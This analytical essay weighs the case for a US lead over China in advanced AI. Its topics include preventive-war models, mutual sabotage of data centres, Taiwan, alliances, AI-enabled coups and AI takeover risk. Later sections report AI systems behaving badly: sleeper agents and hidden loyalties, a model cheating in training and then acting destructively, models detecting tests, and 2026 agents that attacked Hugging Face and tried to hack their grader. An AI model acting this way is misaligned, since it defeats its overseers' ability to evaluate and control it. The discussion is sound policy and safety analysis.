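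Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia, which also invokes American leadership, lobbies to sell more. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit from the build-out he recommended. His financial stake is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't show that he is insincere, since people who believe a forecast often invest accordingly.

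### China's military aims

An advocate can point to the Chinese army even after conceding everything about the companies' motives. Its strategists describe "intelligentization", the adoption of AI throughout the armed forces, as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. Anthropic makes this point, and so does Chan, who does not sell AI models and doubts that Beijing is racing to AGI. He told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence.

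Triolo replies that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because the army can download DeepSeek's models even if the company has never worked with it.

These military aims give the United States good reason to keep its best chips from the Chinese army and to improve its own defences, but they don't show that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. An army can want better drones and faster hacking tools, as most do, without its government believing that a single AI system will decide the contest. Washington has to decide whether China is racing to build superintelligence, because broad controls that would slow such an effort could also persuade China to begin one if it hasn't already.

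## Whether a lead makes war more likely

A Chinese government that expected to lose an AI race could attack instead of trying to catch up. It might strike the data centres where American companies train their models, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of their chips. A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Advocates of a lead want to shift that balance against China soon, so they need some reason to think that Beijing would tolerate this.

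### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to agree on a settlement instead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a country, Strongland, with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. If Strongland gets about 80 per cent of what they are arguing over, each side ends up with roughly what it could expect from a war, without the losses of fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments fight anyway.

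He found two main reasons why governments fight instead of settling. The first is that they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so they may misjudge what the other side would accept. The second is that even governments that understand each other perfectly may not trust each other to keep to a settlement, which is called a *commitment problem*. Suppose the weaker of two countries will be the stronger one in two years. It would promise not to exploit its future strength, because the promise might prevent an attack now. But in two years it would do better to demand more, and no court could stop it. Its rival can foresee this and may fight while it can still win.

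Neither side has to be aggressive for war to start this way. Fearon stresses that Strongland attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears an invasion. Beijing could likewise believe that Washington would never start a war and still expect an America with far better AI to get its way over Taiwan, trade and perhaps even the Communist Party's rule. Friendlier American leaders wouldn't solve the problem, since their successors could change course and would have the power to impose their demands.

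Fearon's best-known case is 1914, when German leaders risked a general war partly because they feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for not being attacked. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there, so Germany couldn't have trusted the promise, and for that reason nobody proposed it.

### A worked example

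Fearon turned this reasoning into a model. Count everything in dispute, now and for ever, as worth 1. A state that is about to fall behind fights now if:

*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, *p*₂ − *c*)

The left side is the value to the declining state of fighting now. It wins everything in dispute with probability *p*₁ and bears *c*, the cost of war, whether it wins or loses. The right side is the most it can expect from peace, and δ is the weight it puts on the future. If δ is 0.9 and each period is a year, this year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years together count for nine tenths. To avoid war, the rising state can hand over everything in dispute this year, which is worth 1 − δ. From next year the rising state is stronger and concedes only what the declining state could still get by fighting. That is *p*₂ − *c*, where *p*₂ is the declining state's later chance of winning,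 or zero if *c* is larger than *p*₂.

The table assumes that δ is 0.9 and that the declining state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today:

| Later chance of winning | Cost of war | Fighting now | Waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | war |
| 35 per cent | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.325 | peace |
| 10 per cent | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | peace |

In the model, if China faces a steep decline and a war would do little damage, even a year of complete American concessions can't make up for what China would lose afterwards. A year of concessions is enough if the decline is only five percentage points. The prospect of a destructive war also keeps the peace, however steep the decline. In practice, no American government would give China everything it wanted for a year, so the model overstates how attractive waiting would be to China.

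The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the state's chance of winning still falls from 40 to 10 per cent, with the cost of war at 0.10, but in equal yearly steps. If the fall takes three years, fighting in the first year is worth 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.28, so the state still fights. If it takes four years, waiting is slightly better every year, so the state never fights. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traced several apparently different causes of war to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power. An AI lead that built up over a decade would therefore be much less dangerous than the burst of self-improvement that Aschenbrenner expects, and less likely to give anyone a decisive advantage.

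Fearon's model is gloomy in one respect, because it lets the rising state keep everything that peace saves. Powell works out what happens when the declining state keeps the savings instead. If it cares about the future almost as much as the present, it fights only if:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

Here Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning, and *d* is the share of the stakes that war would destroy.

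| Share that war destroys | Smallest sudden shift that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 percentage points |
| 25 per cent | 33 percentage points |
| 40 per cent | 67 percentage points |
| 50 per cent or more | none |

If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in the chance of winning is large enough to justify going to war, since that chance can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

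Nuclear weapons make war far more dangerous. Suppose an attack on American data centres carried a one-in-four chance of a nuclear response that destroyed everything the Chinese government valued. That alone would raise *c* from 0.10 to 0.35, enough to change the outcome in the first table from war to peace. China's own nuclear weapons also make war less likely, because a China that could still retaliate would keep much of its bargaining power even if it fell far behind in AI. Fearon argues in his essay for Perry World House that countries will remain vulnerable to nuclear attack after AGI. If he is right, the conditions for war in his own model probably won't arise. But an American project to neutralise China's arsenal would make waiting far worse for Beijing, without making it any more dangerous to attack first.

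A state may also attack because striking first gives it a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful settlement is stable if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs. If war costs each side a tenth of the value of what they are disputing, the threshold is 20 percentage points. Cyber weapons could offer such an advantage because they depend on surprise. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause many wars by themselves, but he thinks they leave less room for a settlement when governments are already in a dispute over something else.

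### When the lead is about to expire

A temporary lead also gives the leader a motive to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war while it was ahead and a 50 per cent chance once China caught up. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a war cost of 0.10, fighting before the lead ends is worth 0.60 and waiting is worth 0.46. Fighting is still worth more if the cost rises to 0.35, because Fearon's model lets China, once it has caught up, take everything saved by avoiding war. Powell's condition is more reassuring, because a 20-point decline justifies war only if war destroys less than a sixth of what is at stake, and a nuclear exchange would destroy far more.

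American officials rejected preventive war between 1945 and 1954, but AI has revived the idea. The analyst Stokes has written that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI, Washington should consider striking the data centres involved, perhaps before the system was finished. He adds that officials would have to weigh the danger of escalation. Data centres have already been attacked in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

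The length of the lead also affects China's motive for war. In the case in the first table where China fights, it would wait instead if it expected to catch up again after two years, because waiting would then be worth about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 it could get by fighting. If it expected to be behind for three years, waiting would be worth just under 0.30 and it would fight. The exact cut-off depends on invented numbers, but a lead that will soon end gives a rival less reason for war than one that will last.

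This favours waiting over consolidating, provided that Beijing believes Washington plans only to wait. Washington would have to persuade China that it wouldn't use its two-year lead to make the advantage permanent, and it can't bind itself to that promise. A Chinese official who had read Anthropic's forecast of a growing lead would have little reason to assume that the lead would end after two years.

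### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the case for racing to superintelligence rests on premises that also make war more likely. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China must regard an American project as a threat to its survival, and attacking the project becomes a rational response. Amodei has written that he wants democracies to have military superiority, which gives Beijing grounds for concern.

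China might stop short of all-out war and use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington wouldn't answer with nuclear weapons. That gamble is dangerous, but it could look better than permanent subordination. China would also have to act before the system existed, because nobody can resist a decisive advantage once a rival has it.

*The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways in which the United States could avoid this danger and finds a problem with each:

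- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But in that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. That would be hard to do with a project that needs enormous amounts of electricity, chips and staff, all of which a foreign government can watch.
- China might think it has a good chance of winning. It would then have less reason to attack, but only because the race was so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

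The longer the lead, the less hope China has of winning and the stronger its reason to attack. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a two-year lead on safety.

Security presents a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the lead disappears, but if they can't, China may conclude that only force can stop the project. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites to keep spies out could even make an attack easier, since there would be fewer targets to hit.

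Wargames offer some evidence that a lead would make war more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a series of games about a race to very advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly went to war with the leader. These games are an imperfect guide to what states would do, because players don't risk losing their cities and they know from the start that the technology works.

Accounting for the risk of war can also reverse a decision to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. But if the project also brings a separate risk of catastrophic war above about 11 per cent, building is the more dangerous choice.

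*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt. In its payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is low because the table makes mutual restraint five times as valuable as winning alone. An advocate of seeking a lead who thought victory could be safe and peaceful would reject these payoffs.

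The argument also depends on both governments holding the same beliefs, and Beijing seems to expect a much longer contest than the American advocates do. Washington might then race without provoking an attack, perhaps because it thinks China will start later. That would be safe only while Beijing still expected a long contest. If Beijing changed its mind partway through, it would be far behind with little time to respond, which is the sudden shift that Powell's condition describes.

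This criticism applies less to Anthropic's version of the argument, because Anthropic doesn't promise a decisive advantage. If AI makes the United States gradually stronger without disarming anyone, China has less reason to risk a war. But a modest advantage makes it less urgent to be first. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the goal of staying ahead in technology generally and objects only to a race for superintelligence.

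### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tried to turn the motive for attack into a source of stability. They named their idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in their RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Every government knows this, which should deter them all from trying. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.

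Research on preventive war gives this idea some support. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that most large shifts in power come from a state's own decision to build weapons, not from economic growth. If a rival can see the programme and would attack it, the state has no reason to start, so the threat of attack keeps the peace. War becomes likely when programmes are hard to see. A state may then try to finish in secret, and a rival that fears a secret programme may attack a state that doesn't have one. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

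MAIM therefore works only if governments can see each other's AI projects clearly, and they may not be able to. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. AI improves a little with every model, so each side could keep going and deny that it was making such a bid, and a rival that waited to be certain might act too late to stop it.

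*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the projects' security would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage them. Anthropic's recent security work makes theft harder, but it also makes it harder for China to monitor the company's models or sabotage them without explosives. The paper rates the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and under an American national project to dominate AI.

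Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think that sabotage probably won't work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a newsletter essay on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to knock out and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In Fearon's model, this lowers the attacker's chance of success. With a war cost of 0.10, if spreading out data centres cut China's chance of winning now from 40 to 20 per cent, fighting would be worth no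 more than waiting even in the most dangerous case.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects stay vulnerable. Once a country has made its data centres invulnerable, its rival has less reason to attack them, but perhaps more reason to attack before that work is finished.

### Reasons to expect restraint

States have often had preventive motives for war, but they have rarely fought for that reason alone. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy thinks such motives are seldom enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon's reading of the 1914 crisis is closer to Levy's view. Fear of Russia made Germany more willing to take risks, but German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

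Erik Gartzke's 1999 paper *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. A lead in AI may make war more likely without making it the expected result.

Political leaders may also not believe what AI researchers tell them. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has ever seen it. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

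How much protection this doubt provides depends on the cost of war. Suppose that China's chance of winning will fall from 40 to 10 per cent if the forecasts are right and stay at 40 per cent if they are wrong. With δ again at 0.9, the model gives the level of belief at which China would fight:

| Cost of war | China fights if it thinks the forecast is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 per cent |
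| 0.20 | 44 per cent |
| 0.25 | 63 per cent |
| 0.30 or more | it never fights |

A government that expects little damage from a war may attack even if it thinks the forecasts are probably wrong, while one that expects enough damage will not attack even if it is sure they are right. Disbelief in the forecasts and nuclear weapons both discourage an attack, and each adds to the other's effect. Fear of damage would deter a government less if it could carry out a limited strike that seemed unlikely to escalate.

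Disbelief in powerful AI may not last. Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the factors that would push a state towards preventive war over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the main message of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since officials need to understand what is coming to prepare for it, but that understanding may make them readier to attack. Advocates of a lead face the same problem, because the speeches that persuade Congress to fund the race can also persuade Beijing that it is about to lose.

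Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack would work. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and missiles would mean open war. But they don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, because it would then no longer doubt the forecasts.

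The difficulty of observing AI progress could make war either less or more likely. A government that can't see a rival pulling ahead feels no pressure to attack before the gap widens. Similarly, overconfidence about the nuclear monopoly may have kept Washington from attacking the Soviet Union in 1948. But hidden strength can also cause wars. In 1904 Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they were sure that Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance if they attacked at once. Japan would have lost its advantage by telling the Russians why, and they wouldn't have believed it anyway. A country with secret cyber weapons also can't reveal them without losing its advantage, so its rival may stand firm in a crisis when it ought to back down.

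Openness doesn't always reduce the risk of war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If China fears that a stronger America would eventually use its strength, inspections confirming that America was getting stronger would do little to reassure it.

Fearon does suggest that a rising state can make itself safer by giving away some of the sources of its new power. European governments did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Washington could let China buy more chips, or could share some American models with it. That would make an attack less tempting but would also shorten the lead, while export controls do the reverse. Amodei's offer of new medicines and economic growth wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would make China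 richer and healthier without protecting it from American pressure.

The Communist Party's interest in going to war may also differ from China's. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the state if winning would help the faction stay in office. If an American lead threatened only China's influence abroad, the Party would still have a lot to lose by fighting. But if Americans meant to use their lead to spread democracy, that would threaten the Party itself, and its leaders might accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

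### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The island's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those Nvidia designs. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Taiwan's chip production gives Beijing a reason not to invade or blockade the island as long as China needs the chips. Either action would probably stop the factories, which depend on foreign machines and materials and on engineers who might flee. That would hurt Chinese labs as well as American ones, because both rely heavily on American-designed chips, most of them made in Taiwan.

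Export controls weaken this restraint. If the United States succeeded in cutting China off from those chips, a blockade would do little further harm to Chinese labs but would still deprive American labs of supply. The advocates' main tool for gaining a lead would then give China a motive to attack the factories that the lead depends on. China could achieve its aim by disabling the factories, without capturing them intact.

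A blockade of Taiwan would close the gap slowly, though, because chips that American companies had already installed would keep running. Suppose American labs would otherwise double their compute in a year, and the blockade stopped them from adding any. By the Institute for Progress's conversion, the American lead at the end of that year would be only a little over three months shorter than without the blockade. If China feared that an American lab was six months from superintelligence, a blockade wouldn't stop the lab in time. It would make more sense in the ten-year contest that Beijing seems to expect.

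The chips also make a peaceful settlement over Taiwan harder. Fearon describes how states may fight to keep a small territory because losing it would weaken them in every later dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. Powell's work suggests that this happens only if taking the territory would cause a large jump in military power. Most disputed land wouldn't, but Taiwan might, because its factories supply nearly all the best AI chips. If the US government believed AI would decide the balance of power, it would be more determined to keep Taiwan out of Chinese hands than if it thought of the chips as valuable exports.

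Building more chip factories in the United States would reduce China's motive to attack those in Taiwan, because an attack would do less to slow American labs. It would also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan, and China might notice this before it notices that an attack would achieve less. While the new factories are being built, China's opportunity to hurt its rival would shrink every year, a condition that can lead to war in Fearon's model.

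AI need not be the main cause of a war over Taiwan. Beijing wanted the island long before language models existed, and it has held back for decades because an invasion would be difficult and the United States might fight. An AI race would add to the reasons on both sides. In a crisis that began over something else, such as an election in Taipei or a collision at sea, each government would also have to consider how the outcome would affect its position in AI.

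## Whether democracies would hold the lead and control the AI

Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026). In practice, a few American companies train the best models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, notes that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever achieved the top score on one difficult science test. These companies decide who can use their strongest systems and when. The American government can regulate them, buy from them or perhaps take them over, while other democracies can do little more than buy from them.

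Forethought expects fewer leading developers over time because training costs are rising, the first company to automate its research may leave the others behind, and a government might merge the projects to keep out spies. An American lead could therefore end up controlled by one company or one government programme. Advocates can reply that this hardly matters as long as American law binds whoever is in charge, but the law might be hard to enforce against a group with far better AI than the police, the courts and the army.

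### What allies supply and what they get a say in

The United States depends on its partners for ASML's chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, fast memory from South Korea and finished chips from Taiwan, none of which it can quickly replace. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to protect these supply chains. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

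Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, three days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi. They promised to protect technologies whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would bring a military or intelligence advantage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Besides the United States, the signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan did not sign.

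Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies, so this is not quite the coalition of democracies Amodei has in mind. Under his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another, and have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join once they met those standards. The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in part, describes signatories joined by an interest in "sovereignty, security, and prosperity", which a monarchy can share as easily as a democracy. Amodei has warned that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres in their countries and use the AI inside for their own ends.

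The allies also disagree about how hard to press China. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports continuing tension over the Match Act, a bill that could eventually impose American rules on companies such as ASML. The Dutch have some reason to complain, because Washington launched Pax Silica in the same month that it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. *Seoul eyes third-country AI, chip projects through Pax Silica* (Korea JoongAng Daily) reports that South Korea has said little in public about its plans to build data centres and chip projects abroad with American firms, because it fears a backlash from Beijing. Even the American government is divided. When Trump ordered a crackdown on chip smuggling in November, his commerce secretary reportedly opposed it (Business Today, *Nvidia chip row effect?*).

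None of this gives the allies much say over how the United States would use powerful AI. The declaration proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, investment hubs, and security, none of which appears to cover who decides when to use an AI system against another country. In Amodei's coalition, each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which would leave the United States free to act alone.

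In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the United States and Britain would not use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in January 1948, when it had no bomb and needed American aid. Forethought suggests a similar agreement as one way to share decisions about AI among countries. The Netherlands and South Korea would have more leverage in such a deal than Britain had in 1948, because they control supplies that American labs need every year. But cutting off those supplies would take time to have an effect, because American companies would keep running the chips they already had.

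Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He means adversaries, but allies without frontier models of their own would be just as far behind unless the United States shared its models.

### How AI could concentrate power at home

Every ruler, even a dictator, needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to turn up. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because most soldiers would refuse to take part and expect their colleagues to refuse too. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this protection, because it could replace the people who might refuse.

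Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot needs 20 officers and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is about 12 per cent. If AI replaces all but two of the officers, that chance rises to 81 per cent. Copies of an AI system are also less independent than officers, so if one copy obeys an illegal order, the others probably will too. This could be a protection, since good training might make every copy refuse, but it also gives a great deal of power to whoever does the training.

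A leader could gain this kind of control openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict, so in some situations the robots would obey an illegal order. A coup might not need a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

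The head of an AI company could also replace his engineers with AI systems that obeyed him, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and eventually models that had it would be running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought says that such hidden loyalties would be easy to discover in today's systems, but that outsiders might not find them if one company's AI was much better than the auditors'.

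A third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to a system that excels at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. They might hack the army's autonomous weapons or build their own. They might also use conventional methods, such as spreading propaganda and exploiting gaps in the constitution, with far better advice than their opponents had.

All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and two of them require governments or armies to use it widely. But the race argument depends on much the same conditions. A government that wants to turn an 18-month lead into military power has to deploy autonomous systems quickly, and Forethought expects that rushing would produce weapons with badly designed chains of command. A single national project would make the lead easier to protect from spies, but it would also give one person or a small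 group control of the best AI. And if the lead were decisive, whoever seized power in the leading country might then dominate the rest of the world. The plan to consolidate a permanent advantage therefore carries more domestic risk than the plan to wait.

Amodei shares much of this worry. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He called it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies as the head of one. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also wrote that some safeguards that stop democracies from turning their armies and spies on their own people were already eroding.

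### The safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought and Amodei propose safeguards that overlap a good deal:

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | One person using an automated army to take power | In a constitutional crisis, it may be unclear what the law requires |
| Divide control of military AI among several officials and suppliers | A single official or company controlling enough force | It slows decisions, so leaders may drop it in an emergency |
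| Let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties | A company head secretly controlling the models | Auditors may have weaker AI and no access to the training data |
| Give legislators, auditors and staff access to the best systems | A few people having sole use of them | More people with access means more chances for theft |
| Let a court or legal panel switch off autonomous weapons | A government ignoring the law | The switch has to work against the people who run the weapons |

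The access rule conflicts most directly with keeping a lead. A government that wants to stop China stealing a model will limit who can use it, but guarding against a coup calls for giving many people access. Forethought's compromise is to share dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, including members of all the major parties, but not with the public. That seems sensible, though it would give a rival's spies more people to recruit.

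Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while seizing power. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because many people would seize power only if it were easy. It also hopes that today's leaders will see that the safeguards protect them all, since none of them knows who will end up with the best AI. That hope is strongest now, while several companies are close together in AI development, because a company or official with a clear lead would have less to gain from the safeguards.

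Amodei would ban democratic governments from using mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and from using fully autonomous weapons domestically. His general rule would let democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The bans are clear enough for a court to apply, but the general rule leaves the government to judge its own conduct. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda, and that they have governance bodies like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. Amodei has an interest in the limits on both companies and governments, since Anthropic would be subject to the company checks and also has a $200 million Pentagon contract, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect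 themselves from their own AI* points out.

### A lead in something nobody controls

All these safeguards assume that the AI does what somebody wants. Tegmark's objection in *The Hopium Wars* is that it won't. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
2. By default, an AI smarter than people that nobody can control ends up in charge.
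3. It makes no difference to this which country built the AI.
4. So the country that gets there first wins nothing, and its lead only brings the disaster sooner.

Tegmark supports the first step by arguing that companies mostly train their models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because it might lose the race and would be safer if its rivals had the plan too.

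The last argument is clever but not conclusive. A company that expected to win might see no need to share, and another could have methods that reduced the danger without being a full plan. Anthropic has published one of its main methods, a "constitution" of values that it trains Claude to follow.

Tegmark wants countries to build "tool AI" instead of racing to AGI. Tool AI means systems that people can control and that help with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. National safety standards would keep AGI off the market until its makers could show quantitatively that it was safe, much as regulators expect a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours. He thinks each country would adopt such standards for its own protection, without waiting for a treaty, and that the United States and China could then press the rest of the world to follow. This works if both governments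 believe that they can't control AGI, but a government that thought its engineers had learned to control it would see the standards as an obstacle.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei and Tegmark disagree about less than the title of Tegmark's essay suggests. Amodei accepts that a data centre full of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if for some reason it chose to, but he disputes the claim that it would probably choose to.

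He thinks the usual argument for that claim relies too much on theory. The argument is that an AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with almost everything. This assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, but Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a mixture of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. Training can then strengthen a good character. He accepts a more moderate worry, that models are unpredictable and some of their odd behaviour will prove persistent and destructive.

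In his November essay, Amodei argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's experiments give some support to both sides. In one, researchers trained Claude in an environment where it could cheat, but told it not to. After cheating, it seemed to conclude that it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it that cheating was allowed in that setting. So a small change in training can make a large difference, as Amodei says. But nobody had foreseen the problem, and he expects many more like it, some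 of which may be discovered too late. Testing before release may not catch them, because a model may recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it believed it was not being tested, it behaved worse.

In January Amodei set a goal for 2026 of training Claude so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution. That may not be enough if there are many copies. If a million copies each took a thousand actions a day, and one action in a million broke the rules, there would be a thousand violations a day. Most would probably do no harm. The danger is that many copies go wrong in the same way at once, which Amodei considers possible because AI companies use similar training methods and most systems may derive from a few base models.

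### What the 2026 incidents add

In 2026, AI agents at several leading companies acted outside their authority. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

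These incidents favour Tegmark in one important respect, because the leading companies did not fully control what they had built, even though their own reputations were at stake. Anthropic's incidents are also a problem for Amodei's reply, since the company has made careful development its main selling point and care has not been enough so far, even with systems much weaker than the ones he expects.

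But the incidents don't establish that control is impossible. People noticed what the agents had done and could study it, and the damage didn't spread. Tegmark's second step, in which an uncontrolled AI ends up in charge, is about much more capable systems. If Anthropic's incidents were milder because it took more care, that would support Amodei's view that the "how" matters. But he isn't a neutral judge of that, and there are too few cases to tell whether the difference was due to care or luck.

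Whoever is ahead encounters new failures first and cannot learn from others' mistakes. The United States was about half a year ahead of China when its companies' agents got out of control, and that lead did nothing to prevent the incidents. A lead helps with control only if the leader uses the extra time to work on it, which is the aim of Amodei's proposals for pacing.

### Would an authoritarian lead be worse?

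Advocates can answer most of these objections by pointing to China as the alternative leader. China's government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and uses AI against the Uyghurs. No independent court could switch off its drones, and no opposition party could demand to inspect its models. Chinese labs publish fewer safety tests than American labs do. Amodei thinks an AI-enabled dictatorship may be the default outcome within China, and he fears a global one if China gets far enough ahead.

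The comparison with China is persuasive about concentration of power, because China already has few of the checks on government that a democracy might lose. It is less persuasive about danger to other countries, because a government can be repressive at home without wanting to conquer its neighbours. An American lead also wouldn't by itself free anyone in China. Amodei himself points out that rival powers could each use AI to repress their own people even if none could defeat the others. To stop that in China, the United States would have to interfere in Chinese politics, which would risk war.

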